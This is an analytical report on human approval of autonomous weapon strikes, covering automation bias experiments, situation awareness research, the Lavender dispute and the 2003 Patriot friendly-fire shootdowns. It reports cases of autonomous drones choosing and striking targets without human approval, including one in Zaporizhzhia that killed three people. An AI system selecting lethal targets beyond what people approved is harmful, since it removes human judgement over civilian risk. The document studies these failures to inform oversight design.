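Requiring consent for weapons ensures that a person answers before aircraft C attacks the vehicle by the wood. The protection this gives depends on what the operator checks first. An approval combines at least four judgements: whether the object is what the software takes it to be, whether it is a lawful target, whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and whether all of this will still be true when the weapon hits. A mistake in any one of them can lead the operator to approve a strike that should not happen.

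### Four judgements in one approval

Suppose C sends the operator a cropped picture of the vehicle, the label "launcher" and a confidence score of 92 per cent. Real software may provide little more. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes a drone the company tested in arctic conditions. For each object, the drone's detector outputs a class, a box around the object in the image, a confidence score and the time.

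| Judgement | What the operator needs to know | What the crop, label and score leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a launcher? | Its size, its appearance from other sides, where it came from and where friendly vehicles are | Parts behind the trees, earlier movements and any vehicle type the software never learned |
| Is it a lawful target? | Whose it is, what the crew is doing with it and whether they are surrendering | All of this |
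| Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | Who is nearby, what the weapon would do if it hit or missed, and what the strike would achieve | Everything outside the crop, and people indoors |
| Will this still be true at impact? | The age of the picture, the weapon's flight time and who is moving towards the target | Everything that happened after the picture |

The share of marked vehicles that are launchers depends partly on what else is in the area, so it is easy to misread a confidence score of 92 per cent as meaning that 92 out of 100 such vehicles are launchers. Suppose the software marks 95 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles as launchers. In an area with two launchers and 500 trucks, it will mark about two launchers and five trucks on average. Fewer than three in ten of its marks are then correct, although it is rarely wrong about any one vehicle.

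Other data on the screen may look like independent confirmation of the software's label when they were calculated from that label. Scaleout's drone has no distance sensor, so the software estimates distance from the object's size in the image and the known size of that class of vehicle. If it mistook a truck 3 metres high for a launcher 4 metres high, it would place the truck a third too far away. An exact-looking position is therefore not evidence that the label is right.

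Even a correctly labeled launcher may not be a lawful target. It may be a wreck, or friendly troops may have recently captured it. To find out, the operator may need intelligence reports, radio contact with nearby units or several minutes of watching the crew. Judging people is harder, since a man with a rifle could be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer.

To judge the risk to civilians, the operator needs to see the target's surroundings, which the crop removes. If the launcher is next to a farmhouse, a tight crop may show only the launcher. Civilians may also be in the image without being marked. Scaleout lists three target types for its test, all military vehicles, and a detector trained only to recognize vehicles would not mark people.

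The situation at the target can also change after the operator approves a strike. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones in September that had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, roughly the speed of Scaleout's drone, covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, and a person can walk about 35 metres in that time. Such drones keep their lock when jamming cuts the radio link, so the operator may see someone approach and be unable to stop the attack.

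A drone may also lose sight of its target on the way. Scaleout's drone then flies to the target's last known position and closes in once it detects the target again with confidence above a set threshold. This confidence reflects how closely an object resembles the target, so the drone may close in on a similar vehicle that nobody approved.

### From one target to a whole mission

One approval can cover a single strike or many. The more strikes it covers, the earlier the operator has to make the four judgements, and the less they know about each target.

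| The operator approves | Example | What a person has judged | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | "Strike this launcher" | This vehicle and its surroundings, shortly before the attack | How to reach it and sometimes when to fire |
| A list | "Strike these six vehicles" | Each vehicle, in some cases long before the attack on it | The order, and whether each vehicle is still the one on the list |
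| A type within an area | "Strike any launcher in this valley before dark" | What is usually in the valley, and how reliably the software recognises launchers | Which objects are launchers, and which to strike and when |
| A whole mission | "Stop the rocket fire from this valley" | The aim, the limits and the general risk | Also which types of object to strike |

An operator who approves a list of vehicles can still look at each one, but the information gets older as the strikes proceed. If the aircraft attack six vehicles at five-minute intervals, the operator will have judged the sixth at least 25 minutes before the strike on it. The operator can reduce this delay by looking at each vehicle again just before its strike, but this is in effect six separate approvals.

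A priority list can rank particular targets or kinds of target. Nemyx ranks targets that a soldier has selected. Russia's V2U drones also attack in order of priority, The Straits Times reports, and the colour of each drone's wings shows its place in the order. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Ukrainian analyses of intercepted V2Us that found no components for operator control, and observers have seen the drones select targets independently. A person may therefore have chosen the V2U's ranking without seeing the objects the software applied it to.

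Approving a type of target within an area changes all four judgements. The operator has to estimate how often the software mistakes other vehicles for launchers in this terrain, rather than identify a particular launcher. The operator also has to assume that every launcher in the valley belongs to the enemy, rather than check whose each one is. The risk to civilians has to be estimated for the whole valley, which may be nearly empty but still contain a farm where a launcher could hide. Finally, the operator has to predict that none of this will change before dark. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes this result in its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to Hindustan Times's summary of that definition, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

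Such an approval is riskier when the commander can't predict what the weapon will find. A commander can predict this fairly well for attacks on warships in a small area of open sea over ten minutes, but not for attacks on trucks in a town over a day. When approving a whole mission, the commander also has to predict how the software will interpret the aim. To stop rocket fire, it might attack launchers, the trucks that supply them or a bridge they use, and each choice would put different civilians at risk.

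### Two drones that chose their own targets

In September 2026, technology sites reported that a drone had picked its own target and bombed it at a winter demonstration earlier in the year. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds in its headline that the drone relied on a "human-drawn map", which suggests that a person drew an area and the drone chose a target inside it.

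Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes what people did in more detail. They set the mission's parameters, which called for attacking an armoured engineering vehicle, and pressed a button to start. The drone, a low-cost munition from BAE Systems Bofors running Scaleout's software, searched for about 200 seconds. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the targets it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and did not need communications, and a pilot was ready to take over.

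Neither Tom's Hardware nor Scaleout's description of its technology mentions a drawn map or area. The organisers may well have set a boundary, but the detailed accounts support only the broader claim that people set parameters and the software chose the vehicle. Scaleout's description, from February, may also concern a different event, since Tom's Hardware treats it as separate and the aircraft and target types differ.

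In the February account, Scaleout's program scores every detected object using a weighted formula whose criteria people can set for each mission. The score can depend on the object's class, the number of sightings and the confidence. The highest-scoring object becomes the target, and if a better one comes into view, the drone can react without human approval. People therefore decide in advance what makes a target important. None of the factors Scaleout mentions concerns nearby civilians.

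The people at the winter demonstration had in effect approved a type of target for one mission. That can be safe at a demonstration, where the organisers can know which vehicles are present and keep everyone else away, but it is much less safe in a city.

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link to their operators, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Hindustan Times. The software on one of them chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. This is strong evidence that nobody approved the final target, but it is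 an inference that the software chose the tanks.

Confirming that the objects were propane tanks would not have saved the three people, because the drone missed. To save them, an operator would have had to notice the apartment building and consider what would happen if the drone missed.

### Automation bias

Even an operator who sees each target may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. This bias leads to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a truck because the software has labelled it a launcher. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by overlooking an ambulance that the software has not marked.

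Cummings studied the US Navy's interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, a task that leaves controllers little time for each decision. Tests of a simple decision aid showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) warns that decision aids are also particularly vulnerable to ethical problems over accountability.

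*Effects of Time Pressure*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. They used it significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. The increased use does not necessarily mean that time pressure worsened automation bias, since a person in a hurry may have good reason to use a tool that works.

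#### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants compared the wings and tail with a guide and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either having had "extensive testing and training" or "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

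People with very little background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI system, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

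These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since the average score on five practice pictures was 2.65, hardly better than guessing between two answers.

#### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets' results with those of people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI system's advice.

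| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two measures of following wrong advice differ because the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They suggest that military and AI training may explain the gap, but they did not compare cadets with and without such training. The two groups also took the test three years apart.

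The last row may not support Kahn and colleagues' reading that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, because the rejection figure probably includes cadets who had nothing to correct. About 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which would be roughly 520 of the 1,180 easier rounds the cadets completed. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it appears to include those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

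Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. In real operations, that would be sensible if the description of the testing were accurate. In the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. The operator of the four aircraft likewise has no way of knowing whether a confidence score is reliable, because that depends on testing that someone else did.

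The percentages probably do not apply to approving real strikes. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas the operator sees the label "launcher" together with the picture and may never form an independent opinion. Nobody's life was at stake, and participants had only one picture to judge at a time. The test also covered only identification, one of the four judgements, and could not measure errors of omission. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had more reason to doubt it than an operator would have with software that is nearly always right.

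### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator approves all 90 correct ones.

| Errors the operator catches | Wrong strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 4.3% |

Human approval can prevent wrong strikes, but it does not guarantee that a target is right. An operator who catches only three errors still prevents three wrong strikes, while one who catches six of ten lets the other four through.

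Now suppose engineers improve the software until only one nomination in 100 is wrong, and the army uses it to nominate 1,000 targets. There are again ten errors, but now among 990 correct nominations. An operator who caught six of the ten errors before may now catch only three. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

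One reason is that attention fades when checking almost never reveals a problem. Another is that the operator's doubts become less useful. Suppose the picture makes the operator doubt eight out of ten wrong nominations and one out of ten correct ones. Among the original 100 nominations, eight doubts are justified and nine are unfounded, so a second look is worthwhile almost half the time. Among the 1,000, there are still eight justified doubts but 99 unfounded ones, so a second look finds nothing wrong about 12 times out of 13. If every second look means diverting another aircraft, the operator will be tempted to stop checking.

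The improved software still produces fewer wrong strikes per nomination, at seven per 1,000 rather than four per 100. But the total rises from four to seven because the army is considering ten times as many targets. More accurate software reduces wrong strikes only if its users do not increase nominations too much.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known dispute over how carefully people check such recommendations concerns Lavender, a computer system the Israeli military used in its targeting process in Gaza. Lavender processed information about people suspected of belonging to armed groups. It was not a system for controlling multiple aircraft, so it is relevant here only as an example of people approving a computer's recommendations.

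In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers. According to these accounts, before authorising a bombing, officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a person Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure the person was male. The military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

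Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders required. The public evidence does not settle how long the approvals took.

The two explanations identify different weaknesses. If officers checked only whether a person was male, they left all four judgements largely to others or to the software. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, they had already made the most important decision for everyone on the list. More time for each name would then have helped only if officers also had further evidence and the authority to apply a stricter standard.

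### Is confirmation only a formality?

There is a good case that human confirmation can become a formality. Software produces recommendations faster than people can investigate them, and most of the recommendations may be right. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, operators grew used to accepting proposals. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

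Armies adopt such software partly to save staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American targeting system Maven let 20 people in one Army corps perform about as well as a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the work it saved was probably searching and sorting, but some of the people who did that work might have noticed an error.

However, the cadets usually resisted wrong advice, which suggests that human review need not be a formality. They could see the relevant features themselves and lost nothing by disagreeing with the AI system. In the harder rounds of the nine-country experiment, where people had less time or the aircraft were harder to see, they followed advice more readily. The evidence therefore supports giving operators time and independent information, although neither experiment shows how much each helps.

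The time an operator needs depends on the judgement. Ten seconds may be enough to compare a wing with a guide, but it is not enough to send aircraft A to the other side of the wood or ask whether friendly troops have captured a launcher. Extra time helps little if the operator can only look longer at the same cropped image. A second reviewer who sees the same image may make the same mistake, so a view from another aircraft may help more.

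The operator must also be free to refuse. If a commander demands a written reason for every refusal but none for an approval, an operator with doubts has an incentive to approve. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might instruct personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would then be to blame for the resulting errors, even if the operator had no bias.

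An operator who is free to refuse the software's recommendation can be wrong to do so. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement. This is a further reason to let software hold fire without the operator's consent until the operator has resolved the disagreement.

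Records of past approvals can show whether operators are checking the software's target nominations. If tests show that the software is wrong about one nomination in 50 under similar conditions, an operator who has approved 500 in a row has probably approved about ten wrong targets.

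## How do operators lose situation awareness, and what follows?

An operator who has lost track of what the aircraft are doing can approve a bad strike even after checking each target carefully. An operator supervising several aircraft is likely to lose track, because they can't watch the others while looking closely at one. By the time they have decided about aircraft C's target vehicle, what they remember about aircraft A, B and D may be a minute old and wrong.

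### A failure at each level

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness are perception, understanding and anticipation, and each can fail in its own way.

Perception fails when the operator misses a change. For example, aircraft B may drift off its route while the operator studies the picture from aircraft C. The map shows B's position, but the operator isn't looking at it. In the first set-up that Porat and colleagues tested, experienced operators took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its planned route. In a later test, operators working alone each watched video from four aircraft at once. They felt lost, and some looked at no more than three of the pictures and neglected the fourth aircraft.

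Understanding fails when the operator has the information but puts it together wrongly. Aircraft A and C may both film the vehicle by the wood, from different sides, and the operator may take the two pictures for two launchers. Porat and colleagues measured a related mistake when operators used several aircraft to watch a building and report the vehicles that came and went. The rate of repeat reports of the same vehicle was 5 per cent with one operator and two aircraft, 15 per cent when two people shared two aircraft, and 25 per cent when three people shared three. The teams saw nearly all the vehicles, but their members did not know which ones their colleagues had already reported.

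The display can make this kind of confusion more likely. In the NASA experiment by Monk and colleagues, the map showed traffic from the viewpoint of one aircraft at a time. If another of the pilot's own aircraft came close, it appeared on the map as an intruder, so the pilot had to remember which intruders were their own. Monk and colleagues do not report that any pilot was misled.

Anticipation fails when the operator expects the wrong thing to happen next. For example, the operator may count on aircraft C to keep circling the wood when its software is about to send it home for fuel. Two of the three losses of safe separation in the NASA experiment were failures to anticipate. The pilots had seen the other aircraft and avoided it, but turned back to their route too soon because they wanted to keep the detour short.

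With automation, operators can also misjudge which mode the software is in. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gives a possible example from crewed aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as steep at a normal approach speed. If so, the autopilot worked correctly, but in a different mode from the one the crew thought they were using.

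These failures need different remedies. When Porat and colleagues added an alert for route deviations, operators noticed them in five seconds instead of three minutes. However, operators found the cause of a fault faster only when they had graphs of how each reading had changed, which cut the time to less than five minutes in 95 per cent of cases. With the graphs, they could supervise only about ten aircraft instead of 15 to 17, because they gave more of their attention to diagnosis.

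### The out-of-the-loop problem

Operators can lose situation awareness when they switch between aircraft. They can also lose it when software does the work for them, even with a single aircraft and plenty of time. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and varied how much control the person kept. They then measured how long people took to make the decisions themselves after the expert system failed.

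People with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered three explanations for the loss: attention fades during monitoring, automation changes the feedback a person gets, and people process information less actively when they only watch. They concluded the third was most likely.

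The rocket launcher mission illustrates the difference between active and passive processing. An operator who divides B's sector by hand has to compare the fuel of A, C and D, notice which of them can see the far side of the wood, and choose. If the software divides the sector, the operator can look at the same fuel readings and map without relating them. When the software fails, that operator has to start reasoning from the beginning.

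*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) reports similar evidence from an experiment on simulated weapon release. It compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers took this as support for leaving the final release to the pilot, but the support is modest because a quick response to a monitoring task does not show that the pilot would also have caught a wrong target.

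#### Eighteen experiments together

Experiments of this kind have few participants and often produce conflicting results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it also took over a later step, such as choosing an action after analysing information, or did more of the same step.

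Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by level of automation and by measured result, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
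| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 (narrowly not significant) |

Operators with more automation performed better in routine conditions but worse after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no medium degree of automation that improved routine performance without worsening performance after a breakdown. This contradicts the common assumption, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that medium automation is best because it keeps the person partly in the loop.

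The harm seemed to rise sharply when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two of them, since the other four have no results for performance after a breakdown. For the operator of the four aircraft, the pattern would mean that software that marks a vehicle as a possible launcher threatens awareness less than software that also decides which aircraft goes to look. The result is a good reason to investigate this boundary, but the evidence is too weak to support a design rule.

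The link to situation awareness is also weaker than the table suggests. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two, including Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that awareness rose. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so part of the measured loss is simply an increase in errors. Two of the four experiments that found no effect used simulated uninhabited aircraft, and one of these was the MIT experiment with four aircraft per person.

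The correlations do not give the size of the loss, which a designer needs to know. If automatic replanning saves the operator 20 seconds on each of 100 route changes, it saves 33 minutes over a mission. The one time it fails, the operator may need an extra minute to recover. The automation is clearly worth having for the time it saves, but if aircraft B flies into range of an anti-aircraft gun during that minute, the operator may lose it, and the saved time does not compensate for that.

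#### The challenge from expert operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model on professional operators in a full nuclear control room simulator. The operators tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure, and the amount of work it automated varied. With more automation, the operators performed no worse when a valve failed, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

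Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. The valve broke, but the computerised procedure kept working, so there was no reason to expect it to make the broken valve harder to deal with. They also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, that eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference, and that the questions in the awareness test were about which readings were important rather than what the readings were.

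The first objection is the most convincing, and it matters for aircraft too. If C's engine overheats, good diagnostic software should help the operator no matter how much of the work it does. If the planning software sends C the wrong way, the operator who has relied on it most may be the slowest to notice. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is consistent with the first case but does not settle the second. Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect applies to experts doing real work is still an open question, and no experiment has answered it for professional operators controlling several armed aircraft.

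### What switching and interruptions cost

Experiments with several aircraft give better figures for delays than for awareness. The table combines results from Monk and colleagues, whose pilots had to avoid other traffic, and from Porat and colleagues, whose operators watched for faults and route deviations.

| Event | Aircraft per person | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding traffic near the aircraft on the main display | 3 or 5 | 12 seconds |
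| Avoiding traffic near another aircraft | 3 or 5 | 14–16 seconds |
| The second of two simultaneous traffic conflicts | 3 or 5 | 28–30 seconds |
| Sending an aircraft back to its route afterwards | 1, 3 and 5 | 46, 60 and 70 seconds |
| Noticing a route deviation without an alert | 5 or 10 | 3 minutes |
| Noticing a route deviation with an alert | 10 to 20 | 5 seconds |

Pilots took only two or three seconds to switch to another aircraft after an alarm. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers about 200 metres in that time, compared with two kilometres in the 30 seconds that a second conflict went unattended, and more than 12 kilometres in three minutes. Most of the delay arose because the pilot finished with one aircraft before turning to the next, or did not know that the next one needed help. In some double conflicts, pilots noticed the second only when its alarm became more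 urgent. They asked for alarms that were easier to tell apart.

Interruptions mostly delayed the task that the pilot had left. Screen recordings showed that a pilot would start an avoidance manoeuvre, look after another aircraft in the meantime and then come back late to the first. Some of the 46 seconds with one aircraft was needed for the manoeuvre itself. The extra 14 seconds with three aircraft and 24 with five are a better estimate of the delay caused by interruptions, although the difference between three and five was not statistically significant.

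These figures measure how soon the operator acts, and a person can act correctly before they understand much of the situation. A pilot who hears an alarm and turns towards the safe heading on the display does not need to know where the aircraft was going. Understanding the whole situation again takes longer. In the building test by Porat and colleagues, one operator with two aircraft needed six minutes on average to get the mission running stably, or two minutes with extra tools for steering the cameras. Teams of two needed ten minutes. These times apply to the start of a mission, so they are only a rough guide to recovery after an interruption, but they suggest that an operator who answers an alarm within 15 seconds may need minutes before they are ready to judge a target.

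### How researchers test situation awareness

The best-known test is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley developed. The researcher stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. For the four aircraft, the questions might be:

- Where is B? (perception)
- Which aircraft can see the far side of the wood? (understanding)
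- Which aircraft will have to leave next? (anticipation)

The researcher then compares the answers with the simulation's record. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used this method on people steering a simulated ship along the Baltic coast. A high workload and an autopilot each reduced awareness, and the two effects added up. In this experiment, the autopilot reduced awareness even when the helmsman was busy, when it might have helped by freeing attention for the surroundings.

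SAGAT has its own weaknesses. It requires pausing the task, which disturbs the work and is impossible in real flight. Operators may also miss a question because they have not memorised a fact that they know where to find on the screen. Another method is to question operators while they work. NASA's pilots received chat messages asking questions such as how many missions they had completed. A slow reply may mean that the pilot does not know the answer, or only that they are busy.

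Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much simpler, but they cannot account for what they have missed. An operator who has not noticed D leaving its sector has no reason to give a low rating, while one who has noticed and is anxious about it may give a lower rating despite having better awareness. Ratings can also reflect how busy people felt or how well the mission went. *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control* relied on questionnaires after each session, and participants reported lower awareness with two aircraft than with one. They may well have been right, since they also made more errors, but the questionnaire alone could not establish this.

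Operators' ratings of their own awareness can also conflict with other measures. In the nuclear study, the operators' ratings suggested that they were more out of the loop with more automation, but their measured awareness went up. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the measurements, while Wickens and colleagues favored the ratings. Researchers who collect both can at least identify operators who are confident but wrong, and who are therefore the least likely to ask for a second look before approving a strike.

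### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

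The British case has the fullest public record. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

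According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. The crew had less time than that to decide, because the interceptor's flight took up part of the interval. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight changed.

The Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, MIT Technology Review explains, so the crew saw a conclusion without the evidence behind it. They perceived the symbol correctly and drew the obvious inference from it. Their failure was at the level of understanding, and it began in the software. According to The Cove, the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. In the inquiry's view, the Army should have based them on the missiles Iraq was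 known to have.

#### Why nobody caught the error

Each of the checks that might have exposed the false classification was missing or weak. The first was identification. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to its crew to be working. The silence looked like evidence of an enemy, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed. If one friendly aircraft in 200 fails to answer, and 1,000 friendly flights pass for every enemy missile, there are five silent friendly aircraft for each missile. (These numbers are invented.)

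The second was communication with other units, which might have known that a Tornado was on its way home. According to a FlightGlobal article, parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit to the Gulf, so the battery worked alone. It was reportedly in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was cut off from other units, not that the computer fired the missile. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched it, so humans were in the loop for this shot, in the terms used for the four aircraft.

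Training was the third factor. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The British inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Such training encourages automation bias, and crews who follow it are doing what their organisation asked.

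The official accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to failed equipment on the Tornado and found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the Patriot's rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors from the British inquiry, only one of which is the state of the Tornado's equipment. The British account explains more, because a failed transponder would have been harmless if any of the other checks had worked.

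Less is public about the second shootdown. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Ten months later, Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue* that the Army investigation was still secret, and asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the Army had given the system too much autonomy, that identification systems had performed poorly, and that the military could not combine data from the Patriot radar with data from other sensors. The board wanted the troops to play a greater part in choosing targets. It still called Patriot a substantial success because the system had shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a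 passage in which the board calls the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and is puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, also blamed the automation and the training. In his view, the Army had turned operators into supervisors of software without preparing them for that job.

#### What transfers to several aircraft

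The operator of the four aircraft faces the same problems as the Patriot crew. Both see a symbol or label, such as C's "launcher" or the Patriot crew's "missile", that stands for evidence they may not have time to examine. Someone else set the criteria behind it, perhaps for a different enemy, and both may lose contact with the units that could correct a mistake. Giving people a greater role does not help much if they see only what the software concluded.

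The Patriot crew's time pressure only partly applies to operators of uninhabited aircraft. The crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed to risk their lives. The launcher by the wood does not threaten an operator at a distant control station, who can usually let C circle and look again. An operator in a fighter, or one defending troops under fire, faces pressure closer to the Patriot crew's.

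The shootdowns are also poor evidence about switching between aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not direct several vehicles, and nothing in the British account suggests that they were busy with another track. It is also unclear whether they lost awareness through passive monitoring, as in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris. They may never have had the information they needed to identify the aircraft.

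### What can go wrong when awareness fails

The most urgent consequence is a missed abort. The operator approves C's attack on the launcher and turns to B's new route. The weapon needs 40 seconds to arrive. Ten seconds into its flight, a tractor comes out of the wood, visible only in the picture from A. The abort control still works, but only the operator can use it, and they don't know they need to. If they take about 30 seconds to get to A's picture, as NASA's pilots did to get to a second conflict, they see the tractor as the weapon hits. They could take longer, because those pilots had an alarm and a tractor may not set one off.

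An operator who is mistaken about which aircraft sees what can wrongly approve a strike. Suppose A and C have both filmed the same launcher, but the software lists two launchers a short distance apart. C destroys the launcher. The operator believes a second one remains and approves another strike on the spot from A's earlier picture, though the people there may now be medics. The operator may have checked each picture properly without realizing that both showed the same launcher.

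Lost awareness can also bring the aircraft into conflict with one another. For example, the operator may send C low around the wood, forgetting that D has already descended there. Collision warnings are a strong defence against this. With them, NASA's pilots kept a safe distance in almost every planned conflict. But no warning sounds if C and D both watch the same side of the wood and leave the other side unobserved, which can deprive the operator of the view they need for the next approval.

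Finally, an operator who has lost track may interfere with a sound plan. For example, the software moves D away from the far side of the wood because A will be there in a minute. The operator notices only that D is leaving and orders it back. Two aircraft then watch the same place, and none watches A's old sector. Extra commands, like those of the OFFSET operator who stepped in early to free blocked vehicles, also take attention away from the other aircraft, so one needless intervention can lead to another.

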